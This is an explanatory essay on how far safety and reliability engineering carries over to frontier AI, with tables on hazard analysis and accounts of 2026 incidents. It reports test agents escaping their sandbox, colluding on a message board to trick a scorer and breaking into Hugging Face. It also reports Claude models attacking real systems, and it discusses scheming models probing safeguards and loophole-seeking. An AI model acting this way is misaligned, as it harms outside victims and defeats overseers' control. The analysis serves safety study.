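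Byrnes, a full-time AI safety researcher since 2021, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He argues that nobody can apply the practices of high-reliability engineering to artificial general intelligence (AGI) today, but also that AGI will be hopelessly dangerous without them. AGI here means AI that can do roughly whatever a very capable person can. Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early designs himself and doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering.

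### What Byrnes's colleagues did

The engineers at Byrnes's firm knew from the start exactly what a device had to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it had to survive. A sensor, for example, might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. The engineers used the tolerances of the parts to build models that predicted how the whole device would perform, how likely each part was to fail, and what would happen if it did.

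Then they tested the models as much as the device. Suppose a model predicts that a bracket will resonate at 140 vibrations per second, but it resonates at 120 on the shaking table. The bracket survives, so a pass-or-fail test would record a success. But the engineers have learned that their model contains an error that might matter in conditions they can't reproduce on the ground. Byrnes values tests that produce a lot of measurements because they can expose problems nobody had thought of.

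Most AI evaluations produce a score that nobody has predicted from an understanding of the model's parts, so a surprising result doesn't show which belief about the model was mistaken.

Nobody could test the Parker sensor in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time. While building it, the engineers checked the code against the design and the design against what the customer needed. They also relied on colleagues who cared about getting things right when nobody was watching, and on a firm that studied its faults and near misses.

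### An AI that founds a company

Byrnes then imagines an AGI that earns $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. Nobody knows what such an AGI should be doing on a given day. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because Amazon had not yet invented it. The AGI would likewise pursue plans that people can't yet imagine, using methods that don't yet exist. It would judge its success by intuitions that a person would need years to acquire, and it would make decisions too fast for people to check.

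The AGI is valuable because its owner doesn't have to know what it should do, so even a diligent engineer couldn't supply the missing specification.

The Codex paper by Khlaaf, Achiam and colleagues distinguishes high-level requirements, which express what a system is for, from lower-level ones that follow from design decisions. On an aircraft project, people write and review the requirements at every level. The AGI Byrnes describes would receive one high-level requirement, such as making money legally, and work out the rest itself.

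### Why Byrnes wants the standards anyway

Developers can test an AGI in a closed environment, but eventually many AGIs will be working around the world, inventing technologies and perhaps able to seize power permanently. Byrnes argues that they have to behave well the first time, just as the sensor had to work on its first pass through the sun's atmosphere. He calls the engineering practices "the bare minimum" for this, because they make the task very difficult instead of hopeless.

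He admits he doesn't know how to apply them. He guesses that the specification would describe the AGI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, and that engineers would need a theory good enough to predict how that disposition would hold up in situations they couldn't test. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for such work, and mostly don't want to do it. He therefore directs Achiam's criticism back at OpenAI and its competitors.

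Despite the insult, Byrnes and Achiam both want AI to meet the standards of serious engineering. They disagree about whether people can make progress now by writing long specifications, which Byrnes considers a waste of time.

Byrnes's argument is persuasive about an AGI that runs a company for years, but less so about current products. One commenter on the essay, who broadly agreed with him about AGI, pointed out that much of the safety work on models like ChatGPT already consists of writing a giant specification. It covers what the model should do when someone asks for a bioweapon, medical advice or an opinion on its own consciousness, and it grows as the models improve.

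Another commenter thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering, since making cars robust is worthwhile even though it doesn't solve every problem cars cause for society. The commenter suggested that developers could similarly aim to make a single language model response resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car to drive at under 10 km/h on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be extremely reliable there and still fail on its first drive in cold rain.

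Reliability engineers would accept that reply, because they define reliability only under given conditions. But many AI products operate under conditions that developers can sample, and 99.99% reliability is worth having there. The disagreement is about how much of the danger lies in conditions nobody can sample, and people who mainly fear an AGI takeover think nearly all of it does.

### Where the eight steps break

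Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two problems, whereas Byrnes treats AGI as a single one. The first comes from machine learning and affects any learned system, even one with a single job. Engineers don't know in detail how such a system works, so they struggle to specify and verify it. The second comes from generality. Engineers don't know where customers will use a general model, which undermines the five steps that come before the system specification.

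A pedestrian detector in a car is a useful comparison, because engineers know its job:

| Step | Learned pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Feasible: roads, weather, people | Hard: customers choose the setting later |
| 2. System requirements | Feasible: detect people in time to stop | Hard: the uses are open-ended |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Feasible: start from collisions | Hard: the hazards lie in an unknown setting |
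| 4. Safety requirements | Feasible | Hard without a list of hazards |
| 5. Requirements validation | Feasible, though never easy | Hard for the same reason |
| 6. System specification | Hard: training determines how it works | Hard for the same reason |
| 7. Verification | Hard: mostly testing from the outside | Hard for the same reason |
| 8. Assurance case | Weak wherever steps 6 and 7 are weak | Weak throughout |

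Bloomfield and Rushby don't list the assurance case as a separate failure, but it can't be better than the steps it draws on.

Giving a general-purpose model one definite job moves it from the right-hand column to the middle one. That is a large gain if modern aircraft accidents come from flawed requirements and not from failures of verification. But verification failures haven't caused these accidents because the aviation industry knows how to verify its systems. Nobody knows how to verify a learned system as well, so such failures may start to cause accidents.

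Safety engineers work on more than simple, deterministic machines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional methods are not enough for AI, but acknowledges that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilistic risks, human operators, systems that engineers can only partly observe, and gradual drift in how people use them. These features therefore don't distinguish frontier AI from the systems these engineers already work on, though other differences are more serious.

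### No specification of correct behaviour

Safety engineers can often specify unacceptable outcomes instead of correct behaviour. A commenter on Byrnes's essay recommended Leveson's methods for this reason. For example, if lightning must not strike a machine, engineers can aim to keep the machine from being outdoors in a thunderstorm without describing everything it does on other days. Another commenter pointed out that the law already lists things that Bezos may not do.

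Byrnes anticipated this objection. He answers that nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey even a rule like "don't break the law", and that a longer list of rules wouldn't help. If the AGI follows only the letter of the rules, it will find loopholes. For example, if it isn't allowed to spend more than $10,000 without approval, it might make two payments of $9,000. If it can be trusted to follow the spirit of the rules, the only rule it needs is "Don't do bad things."

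This is a good argument against relying on a list alone, but a list is still useful. People disagree about what counts as bad, and a detailed specification settles hard cases in advance and gives testers something to check, though it doesn't ensure that the model obeys. Engineers can also enforce constraints outside the model. For example, the bank can add up the day's payments and refuse the second one. Someone has to anticipate the loophole first, which people who design financial controls have a lot of practice doing.

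One commenter asked whether Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, is a step towards a specification of disposition. It probably is. But no document can meet the rest of Byrnes's standard, which requires a strong reason to believe that training produced the disposition described and that the disposition will last in unfamiliar situations.

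### Unlimited uses

Developers can restrict a model to particular uses. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that frontier models have become good enough for companies to use them for narrow jobs instead of building custom systems. A hospital that uses a model this way knows its patients, staff and equipment, so it can carry out a hazard analysis even if the model's developer can't.

Restricting a model to one job gives it an operational design domain, the concept that Khlaaf borrowed from self-driving cars. As the National Academies committee explains, a Level 4 car drives itself only within its domain, for instance in dry weather, while a Level 5 car must drive itself anywhere. Byrnes's company-founding AGI is like a Level 5 car, but developers don't have to start with a system that general.

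The limits are harder to enforce for language than for weather. According to the National Academies committee, it is difficult with existing methods to tell whether a new input resembles a model's training data. Suppose a customer tells a billing assistant that she can't pay because she spent the money on insulin, and asks how long she could safely go without it. Within one sentence, the conversation has moved from billing to a medical question outside the assistant's domain. A car that meets something unfamiliar can slow down and leave more space. The assistant could pass the customer to a person, but it has to detect the change first.

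*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* raises the related difficulty that a safety argument for one product may not hold for another built on the same model, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can use and the habits of its users. The FAA avoids this problem by certifying software only as part of an aircraft. Doing the same for AI would mean assessing far more cases, since a manufacturer brings out a new type of aircraft every several years, whereas thousands of companies can build products on one model in a month. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications in detail, which would show whether the methods work but leave most products unexamined.

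A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed keeping the most capable AI narrow. An AI that only writes mathematical proofs, or only writes software in a sealed environment, could speed up research while affecting little outside its computer. Under this proposal, the public would have access to very good AI, and a few people would use the most powerful systems in controlled settings. High-reliability engineering would help contain these systems.

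Byrnes also argues, in reply to another commenter, that companies have an enormous financial incentive to build AI that can found, staff and run other companies without help. That is a reason to doubt that developers will accept limits, but it doesn't show that limits wouldn't work. The range of permitted uses is a human decision, unlike the difficulty of understanding a neural network.

### Nobody fully understands the model

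According to Khlaaf, the most rigorous methods of checking software assume that people can determine what a system does from how they design and implement it. That assumption fails for trained models, because developers choose the data and the general structure, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

Small changes to a model's input can cause strange errors. The National Academies committee reproduces a photograph of a school bus that a neural network classified as an ostrich after someone altered the image too slightly for people to see. Khlaaf and colleagues found that a single word in a request to Codex often determined whether the code it produced was correct.

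Error rates show the same gap. According to the committee, an image classifier that is wrong 5% of the time on a standard benchmark counts as excellent, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion, a difference of 50 million times. The comparison is crude, because misclassifying a photograph is not equivalent to a crash and the benchmark is old, but the committee's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. It considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, so engineers have to design the rest of the system on the assumption that the learned part will often be wrong.

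Safety engineers have methods for keeping a system safe without fully understanding its internals. The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend can use just a few external measurements to keep a system inside a viability domain, a region of operation in which it stays safe. Similarly, a vet can learn a lot about an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate. For an AI agent, the measurements might be the money it has spent, the files it has changed and the computers it has contacted.

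Guards work less well when the harm lies in the meaning of what a model writes, as with manipulation, because the guard then usually has to be another learned model.

Anton Troynikov, commenting on Byrnes's essay, suggested concentrating on the physical resources that any AI needs. Nobody can predict what a company-founding AGI will do, but engineers can build a switch, isolated from every network, that cuts the power to its data centre, and they can understand and test that switch by ordinary methods. The idea is sound, but people would still have to decide when to press the switch, and OpenAI was slow to stop its runaway agent in September 2026 even after a person had begun to investigate. The switch also wouldn't help if the AGI were already running in another data centre.

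Another commenter's argument implies that people are also components nobody fully understands. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre were aligned, the task would resemble building reliable institutions from unreliable people, which societies know something about. Banks, for example, require two signatures on a large payment. The commenter conceded that the monitors themselves need monitoring. A more basic weakness in the comparison is that two copies of a model have the same training and may fail from a common cause, whereas two bank employees have different histories and interests.

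A spaceflight engineer among the commenters asked why everyone was discussing a specification for behaviour and not one for the training data. Khlaaf also wants formal methods to cover data lineage, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. Aviation engineers trace materials and parts in much the same way. Tracing data would help a developer find a contaminated source, but it wouldn't let anyone calculate the model's behaviour because, as the National Academies committee explains, it is hard even to define which situations a large dataset covers.

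### No history of failure

New technologies always lack a history. Aviation regulators derived their limits from accident records, but nobody has records of an AGI escaping human control. The Parker sensor's engineers had no record of it working in the sun's atmosphere either, so they relied on their understanding of heat, radiation and electronics. Medicine sometimes relies on experience without knowing why a drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they could do so because millions of people had taken it.

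Engineers can manage without an operating record if they understand the system, or without much understanding if they have a long record from similar conditions. Frontier AI is short of both, which sets it apart from other engineered systems more seriously than a shortage of one would.

Some people expect the record to accumulate in time because AI improves gradually and developers can correct each problem as it appears. Byrnes compares this to addressing the worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by testing a bomb a tenth the size, then a fifth, and so on. Successful tests of the smaller bombs don't make the full-sized one safe.

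The comparison is a little unfair to gradual testing. It fits if the dangerous change comes all at once, but AI systems have already caused smaller accidents that resemble the feared ones, including the break-ins of July 2026. Byrnes's own account of engineering also suggests a better way to use small steps. At each step, developers would predict a measurable property, such as how often a model deceives its overseers, and treat a wrong prediction as a warning even if nothing bad had happened. This would test the understanding they need for the final step.

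People can learn from near misses even without a theory of how the system works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a central belief of safety-critical engineering, that people can often anticipate and avoid catastrophes if they pay enough attention to process and learn from near misses. It recommends that auditors of AI companies ask whether staff look for hidden weaknesses, not just whether the company has a safety policy. Learning from near misses and looking for hidden weaknesses are no harder when the system is a neural network.

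Engineers also prepare for failures they didn't foresee. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as moving from normal operation into error and then, if the error escalates, into a safe stop or a loss. Designers can act at each stage by preventing errors, returning the system to normal, making it stop safely, or planning how to recover from a loss. AI developers can use the same scheme to separate harms they can undo from those they can't. A company can restore code that an agent deleted if it has a backup, but it can't undo the leak of a secret, so it has to rely much more on preventing leaks.

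### A model that works against its safeguards

Traditional reliability calculations assume that faults are not aimed at a system's weak points. For example, when computers send a message, they attach a checksum, which is a number calculated from the message's contents. If interference changes a few digits on the way, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. But an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key.

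A scheming model would be more like an attacker than like random interference. Engineers might multiply the safeguards' miss rates and find that very few attempts would get past all of them, but a model that knows the safeguards can search for an attempt that would.

Engineers have long experience with hostile actors, although much of it belongs to security engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the two disciplines, and cite British official guidance with the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe." Dealing with a scheming model takes both, because the model is part of the system it attacks. Security specialists already plan for human insiders, such as a dishonest employee with legitimate access.

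Safety engineers also have a method for deciding how much protection is enough. The nuclear industry extends its design basis to "design basis threats", which describe the attackers a plant must withstand. An AI developer could describe its own model as an attacker, assuming, for example, that it can find unknown software flaws, has read the monitoring code and can leave messages for other copies of itself. Engineers could then assess whether containment would hold against that attacker without settling whether the model wants to escape.

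As security engineers know well, this approach gives adequate protection only against attackers up to the stated strength. Each new model may be stronger. If AI becomes much better at finding weaknesses than any person, experience with human attackers will be a poor guide.

Arguments that don't depend on the attacker's skill are therefore valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of people who fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Engineers could estimate the probability of an explosion, but it is a much stronger argument that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material. The equivalent for AI is to withhold something the model would need. For example, a model can't sign payments with a key that nobody has given it and that it has no way to reach. This argument is weaker than the reactor one, which rests on physics, because it relies on software to keep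 the key out of reach, and software has bugs. Companies also want their agents to have keys, because agents without them are less useful.

Strategic behaviour therefore defeats some engineering methods, chiefly those that multiply probabilities, but not engineering in general. It also means that a reliability engineer with no background in security would be poorly prepared for this part of the work.

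### Rapid change

Aircraft designs last for decades, but a frontier model may last for months, and this affects research priorities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it focuses on protections that developers can introduce quickly at any time and that fit easily into existing training methods. That focus is sensible given the short timeline, but it also steers researchers away from designing a different kind of system that would be easier to check, which safety engineers often recommend.

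Extra reliability also takes time and money. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who had long worked on large cloud systems said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each improvement costs far more than the last, and that builders have to leave out features, make changes more slowly and investigate oddities that have hurt nobody. The commenter expected competitors to overtake any company that worked this way. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a developer can't turn an everyday system into a critical one by trying harder, because critical systems need different methods from the beginning.

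Software may be able to solve part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby worked on a US military research programme that stored safety evidence as data instead of documents, so that software could help assemble and update an assurance case. With this, a developer who replaced a model could see at once which claims rested on tests of the old one. Some of the tools were still immature, and a person would still have to decide whether the old evidence applied to the new model.

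*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) says that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. Leveson argues that fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, even for computer-intensive industrial systems. She is promoting her own alternative, but if she is right, AI researchers who borrow the oldest methods will face the same weaknesses.

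The National Academies committee reports that many official standards don't directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. Much of the established guidance assumes that engineers wrote a specification first. The committee also found "minimal interaction" between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, so few people could rewrite that guidance.

The speed of AI development is the least convincing reason to think the expertise can't transfer, because it comes from companies' decisions about when to train and release their models, not from a property of neural networks. Speed may still be the biggest obstacle in practice.

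### What transfers

System safety and reliability practices that depend on people and organisations transfer best to frontier AI, and those that depend on predicting a component's behaviour from its design transfer worst.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treating safety as a property of the whole system | As it is | A model's hazards depend on its surroundings, as a valve's do |
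| Studying near misses without blame inside a company | As it is | It depends on staff and managers, not on how the model works |
| Hazard logs and named risk owners | As they are | Any organisation can record a danger and make someone responsible for it |
| Independent means of cutting power or access | As they are | Engineers can understand and test the switch without understanding the model, though people must still decide when to use it |
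| Hazard analysis, including STPA | With changes | Analysts may have to measure the model's abilities first, and must repeat the work as those abilities grow |
| Restricted operating domains | With changes | It is harder to detect when a conversation has left its domain than when rain has started |
| Guards around an untrusted component | With changes | They suit limits on money, files and network access, but not harms that depend on meaning |
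| Defence in depth | With changes | The safeguards must differ from one another and withstand a model that searches for gaps |
| Design basis events and threats | With changes | The list has to include the model itself as a possible attacker |
| Safety cases | With changes | Developers must revise them for each model, and Feakins and colleagues find that the AI versions omit much of the original method |
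| Fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment | With changes | They are useful where people have seen the steps before, as in cyberattacks, but not for estimating an unprecedented loss of control |
| A complete specification of correct behaviour | Not yet, for general-purpose agents | Their value lies in doing things that nobody specified |
| Verifying a component against its design | Not yet | Training determines the behaviour, and nobody can read it from the model's numbers |
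| Showing a failure rate of one in a billion | Not yet | Testing can't reach that figure alone, and the evidence that aviation adds comes from understanding the design |
| Predicting performance in conditions nobody can test | Not yet | It requires a theory of how the model's dispositions carry over to new situations |

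## Would more safety engineers have changed what AI companies do?

Hazard logs, named risk owners and independent off switches need no new science. An AI company that lacks them may employ nobody who would think of them. Or it may employ such people and ignore them, because they have no power to insist or because the company gains too much from moving quickly. Hiring more safety engineers would add the missing expertise, but it might do little to give them authority or change the company's incentives.

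Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies spend too little on preparing for shocks because the benefits go mostly to others, while a company that moves fast wins market share for itself. Mengesha adds that managers resist written rules about when to act because such rules limit their discretion. This argument is theoretical, but there is some sign of such competitive pressure. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing of models from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still rigorous and suggested that the description was unfair.

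If an accident happened because a company lacked expertise, nobody noticed the danger beforehand, whereas if the company lacked authority or the right incentives, somebody noticed and the work continued anyway. In 2026, two AI companies published enough about their accidents for outsiders to look for evidence of either.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate environments were using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way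 to produce the answers. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and that one was using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using a message board, and those on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down a server. The security team repaired it and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

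The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not learn of it for another week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

Somebody noticed and the work carried on, but that doesn't prove commercial pressure was the reason. The people on call may not have understood what they were looking at, and OpenAI says it hadn't grasped the wider implications at the time of the July repair. It has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run, which suggests staff had been unsure.

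### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It found four incidents, the earliest in January, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, and says neither knew until the July review. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

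Spot checks of the records would probably have missed the problem. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that had led to a break-in. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Checking whether each test environment was sealed before using it would have been far more effective and far less work. Anthropic says this check would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

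Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that judgement in September. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Researchers reran the worst case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company still believes that sealing the environments would have prevented all of the incidents.

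### What a hazard analysis would have caught

| Contributing condition | Would a routine hazard analysis probably have found it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations | Yes. Analysts ask what feedback each controller receives |
| The warning in May did not reach the people handling the July outage | Yes. It is a missing arrow in the control structure |
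| OpenAI's staff lacked clear rules about who could stop a run | Yes. Carlucci and colleagues found a gap of this kind from public documents alone |
| OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents kept trying | Probably. STPA asks what happens if an action goes on too long |
| Anthropic and its partner left an internet connection open | Yes. Engineers check a barrier before they rely on it |
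| Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were off limits | Yes |
| The software around OpenAI's agents had flaws that nobody knew about | No, though analysts could have assumed that isolation might fail |
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together | Probably not on that scale |
| OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | Only in general terms. Finding the faulty tasks takes machine-learning expertise |
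| Claude explained away evidence that its targets were real | Probably not, though analysts could have refused to rely on Claude's judgement |

These answers were written with hindsight, and nobody has tested them by giving the same facts to analysts who don't know the outcome. Still, the conditions in the "yes" rows are ordinary, and some mattered a great deal. For example, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

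Anthropic's incidents seem to have resulted mostly from a lack of expertise or attention. Nobody noticed them for months, and nobody gained anything from an open connection. The company had also shown that it would commit resources to protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and paused most new features. The company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in partners' environments, where it relied largely on a single layer of defence. A safety engineer defining the system's boundary would very likely have included the partners.

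The same account also contains some evidence of pressure. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

OpenAI's case is more mixed. More safety engineers might not have helped if managers had been free to overrule them. But a hazard analysis before the tests began could have produced a rule to stop the run after any unauthorised internet access. The staff on call in June would then have had much less to decide. Setting such a rule in advance can partly make up for a lack of authority, because people find it easier to follow a stopping rule than to invent one during a busy week.

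The evidence about OpenAI's organisation comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July but excluded the safeguards and the company's response.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson blamed both a lack of knowledge and a lack of care when he resigned from OpenAI. He published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. He thought the summer's mistakes were typical of how quickly and flexibly people at OpenAI worked. He wanted redundant safeguards like those at nuclear plants, so that an occasional human error could not lead to disaster.

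*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson, the departing staffer, on safety expertise: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." That is an argument for hiring safety engineers. But he also complains about the rush between launches, which is a problem of incentives, and new staff would face the same schedule. Robinson led transparency work rather than engineering, so he is a better witness to how OpenAI makes decisions than to whether a reactor's safeguards would suit a language model.

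OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week it shelved the launch of a model called Astra, which had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. That decision suggests the company cared about more than speed, although it was under unusual scrutiny at the time.

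### Challenger

NASA and Boeing had plenty of engineers who understood safety, but both still had fatal accidents. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

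The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' original advice. NASA was also straining to reach 24 flights a year, after only nine in 1985.

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident was surprised that witnesses hardly mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety or reliability engineer to the discussion the evening before the launch. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware.

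The discussion lacked expertise as well as authority. The people in it compared the temperatures of only those flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage, and saw no clear pattern. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four launches at 17 °C or below, but on only three of the 20 at 19 °C or above. A reliability engineer would probably have asked for the missing data. It is harder to say whether NASA would have listened, but a chart of all the flights would have been much harder to dismiss than a concern about cold rubber seals.

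NASA later had its safety office report directly to the head of the agency. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people. The investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. They recommended a separate engineering authority with its own funding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked whether MCAS, the system that later pushed both planes' noses down, was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

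A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had been hurrying to compete with a new Airbus plane and was determined to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised one airline, Southwest, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. An engineer who wanted to tell pilots more about MCAS was therefore proposing something that could have cost Boeing a great deal of money.

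The FAA did not provide enough of a counterweight. In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who replied said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists.

In 2020 Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to put such pressure on these employees. Four years later an expert panel found that Boeing had improved its arrangements but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

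The Challenger and 737 MAX disasters show that a company can employ safety engineers and still ignore them, but they don't show how often this happens. Both are famous because engineers failed to prevent them, whereas a launch that engineers postponed or a design they quietly corrected doesn't lead to an inquiry. Flying would not be as safe as it is if engineers usually failed.

### A regulator that can refuse

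An engineer's objection carries more weight when a regulator may refuse a licence because of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep a reactor shut down, so the company that runs it has a financial reason to listen to its safety staff before inspectors get involved.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal system for frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares how much power each proposal would give the government over releases. Anthropic wants testing modelled on the FAA, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. OpenAI would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

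Anthropic's version gives engineers more leverage, but a test before deployment would not have covered the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that goes further. Under it, the government could block risky training, outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June who saw the alert might have questioned the decision to continue, as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant can.

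Critics object to the delay, the cost and the risk that companies will capture their regulator. The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, which would span many generations of AI models. The wait Amodei describes is far shorter, but it would still take up a good part of a model's useful life. Khan points out that mandatory audits and evaluations could impose a cost on any start-up that reaches the frontier, depending on who pays and where the threshold is set.

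Khan's most serious objection is that nobody has agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers, including loss of control. Without them, a regulator has no basis for failing a model on those dangers. OpenAI's plan would have the government develop the methods together with the companies it measures, and Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is open to influence by whoever knows most about the technology. Boeing's relationship with the FAA is a precedent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can use costly rules to keep rivals out, but Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which makes that motive seem less likely.

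Politics may settle the question before these objections do. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September to set up internal controls. The agreement is voluntary, and Trump strongly opposes government regulation of AI.

### Auditors

Private auditors could start sooner than a new regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The audits would cover models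 that a company uses only internally, which many rules about release don't cover.

The paper warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. It recommends an official body to supervise auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and ways to fund audits other than fees from the audited company. Financial auditing shows why the source of payment matters. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001, while earning more from it for consulting than for auditing.

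The standard that auditors use matters too. OpenAI's June proposal includes a yearly audit, but Khan notes that the audit would test a company against its own framework. If Anthropic's framework had not mentioned its partners' test environments, the company could have passed such an audit while those environments were unsealed.

### Investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. It can demand evidence but can't order changes, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. People can therefore speak to its investigators a little more freely than to a prosecutor.

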